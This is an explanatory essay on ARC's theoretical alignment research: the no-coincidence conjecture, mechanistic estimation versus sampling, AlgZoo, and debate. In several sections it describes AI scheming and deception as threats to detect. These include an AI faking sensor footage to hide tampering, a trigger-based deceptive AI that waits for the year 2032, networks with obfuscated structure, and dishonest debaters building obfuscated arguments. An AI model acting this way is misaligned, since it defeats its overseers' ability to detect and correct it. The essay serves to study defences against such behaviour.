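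This is hard to argue about in such general terms, so in 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated a precise version for circuits. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* uses reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. A reversible circuit C that maps 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

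The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a verifier V, a program that takes a circuit C and a string of advice π and runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size), such that:

- for every circuit C with property P, there is some advice π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

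With n = 1, each string has three bits, and four inputs end in a zero: 000, 010, 100 and 110. A circuit that flips every bit turns these into 111, 101, 011 and 001. None of these outputs ends in a zero, so the circuit has property P. The advice could be "this circuit flips the last bit", which V can confirm by following one wire.

V could also have tried all four inputs, but this becomes impractical as n grows. With n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all possible strings, each of these inputs has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million of them to do so. The chance that none do is roughly (1 − 2^−20)^(2^40), or about e^(−2^20), which is around 1 in 10^455,000. ARC's suggested recipe for random circuits allows fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of this size, so we should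 not expect any of them to have property P by luck. Yet the circuit that flips every bit does have it. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure that can be described in a short piece of advice.

V may accept circuits that lack property P, as long as they make up no more than 1 per cent of random circuits. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern, without using the first n. The first n bits then don't affect whether the output ends in n zeros, so only 2^n separate cases matter. Each has about a 1 in 2^n chance of giving such an output, and the chance that none of them does is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. Some circuits like this therefore have property P by chance alone. V has to accept those, so it will probably accept many similar circuits that lack the property.

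Without this allowance for mistakes, V would have to reject every circuit that lacks property P, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means roughly that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists, as well as ARC, think NP = coNP is false.

### Is the conjecture true?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation. Small cases look encouraging. In the comments on *A computational no coincidence principle*, ARC reports that the small circuits it generated with property P had very obvious structure. An analogous statement that ARC looked at, about counting triangles in random graphs, turned out to be true, but only because the setting was too simple to be interesting.

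Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to the same discussion. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* takes the same view. The post shows that, given one extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version in which V errs as rarely as one likes, although V may become much slower. It also points out that refuting the conjecture would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. A refutation should therefore be very hard to find, and the lack of one so far is only weak evidence that the conjecture is true. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it.

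One commenter objected that most mathematical truths are arbitrary. If a simple program stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be no better explanation than that it does. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, replied that the principle applies only to facts too surprising to arise by chance. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten should be true for no special reason. Property P, by contrast, is so improbable that no circuit should have it by chance.

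A harder case for ARC is the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of four there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, wrote in 2025 that ARC had looked for a simple argument for the conjecture and found none, although mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true. ARC was therefore more or less committed to believing that either the conjecture was false or everyone had missed a simple explanation.

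The computational conjecture also does not directly cover the networks ARC cares about. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a first step towards a version for neural networks. Their rare property is that a network never gives an all-negative output on a chosen set of inputs. For this to be a real coincidence, the network's outputs on different inputs must be almost independent. They showed that a wide network with random weights, set up in a natural way, meets this condition only if its activation function (the simple function each neuron applies to its input) is nonlinear and averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. The common function tanh qualifies, but ReLU, also common, qualifies only if one subtracts about 0.4 from it. Otherwise, the outputs on different inputs become more alike as the network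 gets deeper, and a strange-looking pattern may not be a coincidence.

Dunbar and Aaronson think that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. ARC has said that a refutation might make it lose faith in explaining networks and change direction. A proof would help ARC less than a refutation would hurt it, because trained networks are not random and the conjecture is only that suitable advice exists, not that anyone can find it.

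### Could a network hide its structure?

The breaker can exploit the fact that an explanation may exist without anyone being able to find it. Cryptographers study obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. Most of them believe that a form called indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. If two programs of the same size always produce the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody with realistic computing power could tell which one an obfuscated version came from. In its June 2026 account, ARC concedes that if a network's weights were obfuscated this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case.

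This does not refute the no-coincidence conjecture, because the advice could include the original program and the random choices used to scramble it. V could then repeat the scrambling, confirm that the result matches, and examine the original instead. The structure still exists, but someone who has only the scrambled program can't recover it.

ARC proposes to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. Whenever the network learned a fact, the same fact would go into the advice. For example, an AI might learn that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but damages the ozone layer. With this fact in the advice, developers could correctly estimate the harm from the AI's plans, even if no person knew the fact.

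The answer removes the breaker's clearest example, because an overseer who has watched from the start is in a much better position than one who sees only the finished weights. But ARC has not shown that structure is visible while it forms. Each training step slightly changes a huge number of weights, and the breaker can imagine a network whose structure is already scrambled as it forms. To rule this out, ARC would need to show that each small change to the network has an explanation that takes about as little computation to find as the change itself.

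Watching training from the start may also be expensive. Matolcsi pointed out that a company might keep retraining a base model it had built years earlier, so ARC would have missed the formation of most of the model's structure. He thought ARC accepted that this could make the plan fail, and that it might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

### Which facts need no explanation?

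Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its agenda. He thought the ambitious version had about a zero per cent chance of working, while his colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20 per cent. ARC supported him in writing up his doubts, and Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended the resulting posts.

He worried most about facts that a network simply absorbs from its data. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history, so an explanation of the network has to accept this as a brute fact. But if ARC accepts some brute facts, it needs a principled way to reject "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to", because accepting that one would leave deception as hard to detect as before.

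In 2025, an ARC researcher replied that a formal theory of explanation would be valuable even if the details of the larger plan changed. Matolcsi answered that such a theory still couldn't avoid the problem. After talking to others, the researcher agreed that Matolcsi was basically right about any realistic use in alignment, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. ARC still thought it easier to develop explanations first, although the researcher now saw some value in working on both in parallel.

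Christiano gave a bolder answer after he returned to ARC in 2026. ARC had once expected to accept some logical facts, too, as brute facts with no explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This was worrying because "the model tells the truth" might be another such fact. ARC now thinks that everything a computation does has an explanation, and that brute facts enter only through data from an unknown source. For instance, it should be possible to work out from a chess model's structure that losing its queen makes it 96.2 per cent less likely to beat a particular opponent, and this estimate should be more accurate than one based on playing a batch of games.

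Christiano also wants the facts about the data to be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" corresponds to a tiny part of a model, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the whole model. No sensible learning method would adopt such a complicated claim as a basic fact about the world.

This answers Matolcsi's question of where to draw the line, at least in principle. In practice, ARC still has to separate learning about the world from examining the network's machinery. In its June 2026 account, ARC argues that developers can safely learn about the world from samples because nothing has shaped the world to fool them, whereas training has shaped the network to look good to people. Someone could still poison the data on purpose. Christiano expects to be able to test the separation fairly quickly, but only once ARC can explain networks that work in purely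 computational settings, so ARC has deferred that part of the objection until then.

### What should the search spend its effort on?

Matolcsi's second major objection was about capacity allocation, or how to divide a limited budget among all the things one could explain. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards good explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the parts of the network that matter for deception.

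One reply in 2025 was that training already solves a similar problem. Gradient descent somehow settles which facts a network should memorise and which it should derive from general rules, and a well-designed search for explanations might make the same choices. Matolcsi said the search faces an extra challenge. Training only has to find whatever improves performance, but the search also has to uncover scheming, which may not affect performance, without wasting effort on countless other things that don't affect it either.

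By 2026, ARC hoped to build one explanation for the whole network as it trained, rather than choose one for each question as before. A network with a trillion parameters would have an explanation of roughly the same size. The explanation would record all the structure the network had learned, so nobody would have to decide in advance which parts were worth explaining. ARC would combine the explanation with a procedure that gives better estimates the longer it runs, dealing with as much of the remaining unstructured detail as time allows.

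If this worked, it would answer most of the objection. But ARC now has to explain everything the network has learned, which is a much larger task than the difficult choice it replaces. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network. ARC still has to choose which facts about the outside world to model. Christiano proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the network's performance, which should cover at least everything the network itself could have learned. He said this had received less attention than the other questions, although he felt fairly good about it.

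### Explanations that appeal to goals

Some explanations refer to what somebody wants. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to stack the shelves, and he doesn't need to know how they do it. An explanation of how an AI protects a diamond would need steps like this whenever other people or AIs were involved. But "the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" is equally true of an AI that guards the diamond and one that fakes the footage. Matolcsi never learned how much of an explanation could rely on goals in this way. The danger is greatest when the AI delegates work, because it might hire people or build another AI to do the tampering.

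Christiano agreed that if an AI builds another AI, developers will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned. The first AI will be uncertain too, and ARC doesn't promise that an aligned AI will succeed in aligning its successors. ARC would offer AI researchers the same techniques it offers human ones. This limit is reasonable, but it answers the objection only for an AI that delegates in good faith and gets a bad result. If an AI delegates in order to cheat, that is a failure of the first AI, which ARC does need to detect. ARC's usual principle is that an explanation should contain whatever the AI knows, including that its helpers will tamper. Matolcsi had already said that he didn't understand how to make this principle precise, and Christiano's reply did not explain how.

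Matolcsi's objections to anomaly detection are also still open. If a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots and the AI shoots them down with its own, the diamond stays in the vault for a reason that never came up in training. He doubted that any rule would count this as normal and tampering as abnormal. An AI that has been scheming all along raises the opposite problem. When it betrays its developers, it may be acting for its usual reason, to gain power in the long run.

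ARC's later proposal for telling good surprises from tampering relied on the fact that half-finished tampering tends to look incoherent. If half the steps are removed from a plan to fake the footage, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault. An honest plan with half its steps removed may let the thief take the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. The test can wrongly implicate an honest AI, however, when a robber is tampering with the cameras and the AI is defending them. Removing half the AI's steps leaves half the cameras undefended, so their footage conflicts and the AI appears to have tampered with them. ARC had no solution to this when Matolcsi left.

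Christiano admitted that the changes since 2025 make ARC's agenda look much more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps, but he denied that it was a shell game. He thought that ARC was working on the hard part first and that it made sense to leave the question of real-world data until later. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

Christiano's defence has some merit, because a plan that puts its hardest claim first can fail sooner. But in 2021 he was wary of assuming that some part of an algorithm would work, and ARC's plan now rests on the assumption that it can find explanations. Matolcsi had proposed a test of this assumption in 2025. He said that if ARC found one method that could explain several small networks, each doing a different algorithmic task, he would be extremely impressed and would have some hope that the method could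 work on realistic models.

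## Can neural networks be explained well enough for the plan to work?

To pass Matolcsi's test, ARC would first need a way to tell whether it had explained a network. Its goal of competing with random sampling provides one. Given the same amount of computation, an explanation should let a computer estimate a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would.

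### A catastrophe that testing would miss

To train an AI to lower its estimated rate of catastrophes, developers need a way to recognise a catastrophe. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center proposes a second system that labels each of the AI's outputs as catastrophic or not. Even with a perfect detector, random tests would almost never turn up a rare catastrophe, so developers would also look for the kinds of input most likely to cause one.

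Very rare failures matter because they can become common when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive AI that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. All three then hold for one input in 10^18, so developers who rely on sampling would need about 10^18 trials to expect a single case. If they know about the three conditions, they can estimate each probability separately with about a million trials, or 3 million in all, and multiply the results. The answer would be rough, since each condition would turn up only about once. With 300 million trials, they could estimate each probability to within about 10 per cent, still using only a tiny fraction of 10^18 trials.

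The calculation works only if the conditions are independent. If the AI brings about all three on purpose whenever it decides to cause a catastrophe, they could occur together as often as once in a million inputs, a trillion times the estimate. An explanation therefore has to capture how the parts of a network work together.

### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that "mechanistic" estimates can always do at least as well as random sampling. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is that an estimate must not rely on the assumption that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones.

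Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a crude analysis suggests that its outputs average zero. Someone checks 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at about 100 in a million, or 0.0001, because without an explanation for the 1s, it still uses the average of zero for the unchecked inputs. If the network really does output 1 for every input, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator needs that explanation to give the right answer. The estimator isn't allowed to extrapolate from the checked inputs alone because a deceptive AI's behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

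An example shows how such an estimator could keep up with sampling. Suppose a circuit with 100-bit inputs outputs 1 for 49 per cent of them, while a crude analysis predicts 50 per cent. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 trials. By the no-coincidence principle, a difference this large must have a cause that can be explained. Perhaps two parts of the circuit use the same input, so their results are correlated. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit just happens to output 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 possible combinations. An estimator given the fact that only ten bits matter can check all 1,024 combinations, which is less work than taking 10,000 samples.

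In its average-case form, the MSP states that every network architecture M has an estimator G. The estimator receives a network's weights W and a tolerance ε, and it meets three conditions:

- G takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- Averaged over random weights, G's squared error is no larger than sampling's: E_W[(G(W, ε) − E_x[M(W, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_W[Var_x M(W, x)], where x is a random input.
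- G is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, G has to match the accuracy of 10,000 samples for about the cost of 10,000 samples.

Random weights contain no learned structure, so in this form G needs no explanation of them. The full form covers networks with any parameters θ, including trained ones. For every θ there must be some advice π, at most a constant multiple of θ's length, that describes the network's structure well enough for G(θ, π, c, ε) to meet the same conditions. The extra input c is a randomly chosen question about the network, included because the advice could otherwise simply state the answer. The error is averaged over these questions. For a chess network, c might be a starting position and x the random choices during a game.

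Advice is only useful if someone can find it, so ARC has a third form, called "train and explain". For every training algorithm T, there must be an explaining algorithm E that takes at most a constant multiple of T's running time. E follows the training and produces the advice as the network develops. The error is now also averaged over the random choices made in training. If explaining took as long as training, it would double the computation required. ARC considers that a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe, though a company in a close race might disagree.

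### How cumulant propagation works

ARC's main mechanistic method so far is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first is the mean, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth how heavy its tails are. A normal distribution's cumulants beyond the second order are all zero, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from normal. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before.

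A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to do by hand:

1. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. The hidden neurons first compute z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁. Their variances are 2 and 1. Their covariance is 1, because both contain x₁.
3. Each hidden neuron then squares its value. Squaring a normal variable with mean 0 and variance v gives a mean of v and a variance of 2v², so the squares have means 2 and 1 and variances 8 and 2. Their covariance is twice the square of the old one, which is 2.
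4. The last neuron computes u = z₁² − 2z₂². Its mean is 2 − 2 = 0, and its variance is 8 + 4·2 − 4·2 = 8.
5. The network outputs u if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If u were normal with variance 8, the average output would be √(8/2π), or about 1.13.

The true average is about 0.90. The estimate is too high because u, unlike a normal variable, is often very close to zero and occasionally very large. The third cumulant of u is zero, but its fourth is 384, and the standard correction for this lowers the estimate to 0.85.

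| What the estimate includes | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| Means only | 0 |
| Means and variances, but not covariances | 1.60 |
| Means, variances and covariances | 1.13 |
| Third and fourth cumulants as well | 0.85 |
| True average | 0.90 |

Sampling would need roughly 1,100 runs for its typical error to be as small as that of the 0.85 estimate.

Squaring keeps the arithmetic simple. For other activation functions, the method uses a Hermite expansion, which approximates the function with a polynomial that fits best where the neuron's values are most likely to fall.

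### Where it beats sampling

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied this method to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer. Each network had n neurons per layer and random weights with variance 2/n. The algorithm had to estimate a given network's average output over normally distributed inputs from its weights, without running the network.

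Width helps because each neuron sums many weakly related signals, and such sums are close to normally distributed. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width. With K = 3, doubling the width of an already wide network should cut the squared error to about an eighth.

A naive version doesn't achieve this. As a network gets wider, the covariance between two different neurons shrinks, but each neuron's variance does not. An approximation that is harmless for two different neurons can therefore leave an error that doesn't shrink with width when the same neuron appears twice. Wu and colleagues handle these repeated cases separately. When they removed this adjustment as a test, the error stopped falling with width.

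The theorems cover networks of any fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. For a network of width n, sampling takes about n²/ε² steps to reach a squared error of about ε², because each run involves about n² multiplications. The basic algorithm matches this up to a constant factor. A version that stores its largest table of cumulants in compressed form takes about n/ε² steps, provided ε² is no larger than about 1/n². At a width of 1,000, this version could be about 1,000 times faster than sampling, although the constant factor also depends on depth.

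Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on networks up to 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion random inputs to get the reference answers. At width 256, the compressed versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they fell behind sampling once K reached 4. The researchers conjecture that, with L hidden layers of width n, the error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, so greater depth cancels the benefit of greater width. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code does less well in running time, because it spends most of its time on small operations that barely affect the count.

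The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. The researchers made the network output 1 only when a final value exceeded 3, then estimated how often this would happen. With enough compute for about 5,700 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The mechanistic estimate had a relative error below 30 per cent for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, and it still beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

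Developers can also train a network to lower such an estimate. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees cover only random networks.

These results are good evidence for the average-case MSP in one important setting. Nobody yet knows whether mechanistic estimates can match sampling as depth grows without limit, or as the required error shrinks while the width stays fixed. The results also provide little evidence about whether anyone can find explanations of what a network has learned, because they concern random networks, which have learned nothing.

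### The contest on deeper networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped that others could extend the method to deeper networks. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited contestants to estimate the average outputs of random MLPs with a fixed computing budget. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not sample at all.

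In the first scored phase, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, reports in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to make cumulant-based methods more competitive.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), collects the contestants' published findings. Several teams had built the same set of 66,048 directions, spread very evenly over the space of possible inputs. The best new mechanistic estimator in the census cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77 per cent, but its error was still about eight times that of the best sampling design on the same networks. Another contestant tested the limit of the approach by giving an estimator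 the true means and covariances at every layer. That estimator would have placed only about fifth, so better estimates of those quantities would not have been enough to win.

These results count against ARC's expectation, at least for networks of this shape. They are weaker evidence against the MSP, which only requires mechanistic estimates to match ordinary random sampling. One team found that ordinary sampling had more than twice the error of the evenly spread directions, though this accounts for only part of the eightfold gap. The results bear more directly on a bolder conjecture by Wu and colleagues, that a mechanistic method can match any estimation method if it can use information about how the network came about. But a few months of unsuccessful entries don't show that no such method exists.

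In a separate account, jamesrahenry reported that sampling overtakes the analytic methods at about 24 layers in networks 64 neurons wide, and beyond 48 layers in networks 1,024 neurons wide. If this is right, the second phase should have suited ARC's approach much better. That phase closed on 17 October 2026, and according to a participant's post on the AIcrowd forum, winners were to be announced on 15 November. ARC and AIcrowd do not appear to have published final results by early December.

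The contest was also an experiment in using AI for theoretical research. ARC can now frame some of its core problems as scores to improve, a kind of task that suits AI systems well. jamesrahenry reports that nearly every late write-up disclosed that AI agents had run most of the experiments while people directed and checked them. ARC may be able to improve its estimators much faster than its small staff could alone. It is less clear that AI can help as much with problems ARC hasn't yet turned into a score.

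### Networks that have learned something

Cumulant propagation assumes that low-order cumulants matter most, so it can ignore the rest. This assumption holds in wide random networks, but training can break it because the important cumulants in a trained network may be of high order.

ARC's first serious attempt at trained networks used an MLP with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer of weights was trained. The advice would contain the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, and ARC believed it could learn these during training. ARC said that by November 2025 it had a way to turn the coefficients into an estimate if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it did not yet have an efficient way to do this in general.

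The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, shows how hard it is to explain even tiny networks. ARC has studied one family of these models for the longest time. Each model in it reads a list of numbers one at a time and reports the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
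|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

With two numbers, the network only has to find the smaller one. Its choice follows a simple linear rule in each of six regions. In four of them, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network compares the numbers with coefficients that differ by about one part in 2,048, so it errs only when the numbers are almost equal. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of trials.

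The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so ARC could not check them one by one in the 432-parameter model. Instead, it looked for neurons with recognisable functions. One neuron stores roughly the largest number so far, ignoring the latest, and others help compute the largest number with one input left out. ARC learned enough to build a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate, with 22 hidden neurons instead of 16. But it still could not explain why the trained model is 95.3 per cent accurate. It had traced only five of that model's 16 neurons, most of the others had dense connections, and ARC had not accounted for the errors in its approximations.

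The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would consider matching sampling on this model a major breakthrough. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He presumably meant explaining them with a general method, since ARC had already analysed the smallest models by hand. A commenter replied that they had calculated the 432-parameter model's accuracy from its weights and that the result agreed with sampling. ARC's challenge also requires a method to do as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, on average over altered versions of the model. The comment did not report such a comparison.

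In its June 2026 account, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that fully understanding some good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". A model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times the size of the small model ARC is stuck on. If ARC found a general method, closing this gap might mostly require more computing power, but without one, success on a few more small models would be little evidence that large models can be explained.

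Real-world data poses another difficulty because ARC's theorems assume inputs with a known formula. Nobody has a formula for what people ask a chatbot, so ARC would have to learn about those inputs from samples.

This can work very well in a simple case. Suppose a warning light comes on when a measurement exceeds 3, and the measurements are normally distributed with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean that is actually 0. The light would come on only once or twice in 1,000 measurements, so estimating its frequency by counting would give a typical error of about 86 per cent. Using the same measurements to estimate the mean, then calculating the chance of exceeding 3, would reduce the typical error to about 10 per cent. But if real measurements had heavier tails than a normal distribution, the calculation could be badly wrong. The Alignment Research Center had spent very little time on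 such problems by June 2026, although it thought they had become well-defined technical questions.

The plan also needs a mathematical definition of what the AI should be rewarded for, which the June account calls the most neglected part of the agenda. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests estimating the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. That chance should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model could fool the investigators too.

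### Christiano's two bets

ARC's plan depends on two bets that Christiano sets out in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. Someone who simulates billiard balls may be surprised to find more of them on one side of the table, but in essentially every such case people have eventually understood the result well enough to predict it from the dynamics. Machine learning is the exception so far. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. Christiano thinks neural networks are more complex than other computations but not different in kind.

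The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, though he gives this less than even odds. Mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of interesting phenomena and reliably explained them. Gradient descent finds much more complicated behaviour in networks, so perhaps it could also find the explanations if researchers knew how to set up the search.

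The history of mathematics supports the first bet better than the second. People have sometimes noticed a pattern quickly and taken generations to explain it. ARC can reply that it needs only a good estimate, which is usually much easier to find than a proof. But a constant factor that seems harmless in mathematics could make an explanation too expensive for a company. If training a model costs a billion dollars and explaining it costs a hundred times as much, nobody will pay for the explanation even though it exists.

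AlgZoo is the most relevant evidence so far, and it is discouraging. Gradient descent produced a 432-parameter network that mostly does its job, and researchers have put substantial effort into explaining it without success. But they worked largely by hand, and the second bet is about an automatic search that nobody has designed yet. The evidence would be much stronger if ARC had a precise method for searching for explanations and that method failed on networks this small.

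Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which would take more than both bets being right. ARC would also have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, do so with real-world data, and get estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling cannot, all before superhuman AI overtakes its researchers. To use made-up but plausible numbers, suppose the first bet has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the second has a 40 per cent chance if the first is. The chance that both are right would be 36 per cent, so an overall chance of 10 per cent would mean that ARC achieves its goals in time in a little over a quarter of those cases. The plan could then easily fail even if Christiano is right about how networks work.

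Christiano thinks ARC might discover within 6 to 12 months that it has failed, and that period will end between February and August 2027. He says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training. This makes the second bet easier to test than most claims in alignment theory, because researchers can compare the compute needed to explain a network with the compute needed to train it at several sizes. But ARC first needs a method that works at the smallest size.

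### Is this still a search for a compact worst-case solution?

ARC has proved results about average networks, but a breaker can choose the worst one. A trained network is also far from average, since training selects it from an enormous number of possibilities. The full MSP still covers every setting of the parameters, so ARC is still aiming for the worst case and is using the average case to get there.

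One possible route is compression. If a network has structure, it should have a shorter description, just as a computer can store a picture of a chessboard as a short rule instead of a list of pixels. A fully compressed description should look random, so an estimator designed for random programs might work on it. Alignment Research Center researchers therefore think that an average-case solution for a type of network that can run any program, such as a recurrent network, would be a major step forward. In November 2025, they had no solution even for random recurrent networks, and they were unsure whether anyone could find the compressed description in the time it takes to train the network.

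One complication is that a short program can reproduce the whole network of AlphaZero, an AI that taught itself board games, but only by repeating all its training. The program needs just the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. In its June account, the Alignment Research Center suggests that good advice might be a series of programs, from the shortest and slowest to longer, faster ones.

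The "train and explain" form can be read as a round of the builder-breaker game. The breaker names an architecture, and the builder supplies an estimator. The breaker then names any training algorithm, including one designed to defeat that estimator, and the builder replies with a way to explain the networks that algorithm produces. This is still close to a worst-case standard, but it is more lenient than the one Christiano set in 2021. The builder may choose a different explaining algorithm for each training algorithm. And because the error is averaged over the random choices in training, the estimator could be badly wrong about one training run in a million, which would have been a failure story in the original game. Developers could reasonably accept that risk, since they train few frontier models.

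The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is also less committed to complete success than it was. It attributes its ambition to its worst-case methodology, but says it now focuses more on applications where partial success could still be useful, such as estimating rare failures. An estimator that worked on most real networks would be valuable even if a breaker could invent a network on which it failed.

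The solution could still be compact, even though the explanation of a trillion-parameter model would be about as large as the model. People would not have to write or check the explanation themselves. Gradient descent is an algorithm that fits on a page, and it already produces a trillion weights. If a similarly short algorithm could produce the explanation, the scheme would rest on a few ideas that people could examine on paper.

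ARC doesn't have such an algorithm yet, and its progress looks less compact than this ideal. It has built estimators for one kind of problem at a time, and in June it was still learning "new and important lessons" from each new architecture. It suggested that one academic work on transformers and another on Turing machines. If every architecture and every kind of structure needed its own method, the estimator would itself need a long tail of fixes. A single estimator that could handle any program, given suitable advice, would avoid this, because any network can be written as a program. The MSP implies that such an estimator exists, but not that it is short or that anyone can find it.

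People would also have to trust an explanation they could not check. ARC does not require the estimator to verify the explanation it is given, because some true facts about a network have no short proof. For example, if training tried many random networks and kept an unusually unlucky one, the explaining algorithm would have access to this fact but might have no short proof of it. The breaker would therefore have to look for flaws in the algorithm that writes the explanation. Whether people could do that on paper depends on how short the algorithm is.

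## How have other long searches on paper ended?

Christiano's hope for worst-case alignment rests partly on his claim in *My research methodology* that theory problems surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear account of why there isn't one. ARC has found neither since 2021, but some other searches have run long enough to test the claim. The search most similar to ARC's concerns an alignment scheme that Christiano helped invent.

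### Debate and the hidden flaw

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs debate a question too hard for the person judging them. One AI supports its answer with several smaller claims. The other picks a claim to dispute, the first AI breaks that claim down further, and they continue until they reach a claim the person can check. The person examines only one path through an argument that may be enormous.

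*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value. The two AIs trace the disagreement to a single library call, and then to which version of the library is in use. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

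"AI safety via debate" (2018) showed that, in theory, a judge could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A later rule, which lets each debater question a saved copy of the other, extended this to problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Both results assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

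*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that when people played the debaters, a dishonest debater could often construct an "obfuscated argument". Both debaters know its conclusion is false, but only a few of its many steps are wrong, and neither knows which ones.

Standard tests quickly show that the number RSA-2048 is not prime, but they don't reveal its factors, which are far harder to find. A dishonest debater can deny that it has any prime factors by picking some number X and claiming that none is smaller than X and none is larger. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could always tell which one to dispute would be able to factor the number.

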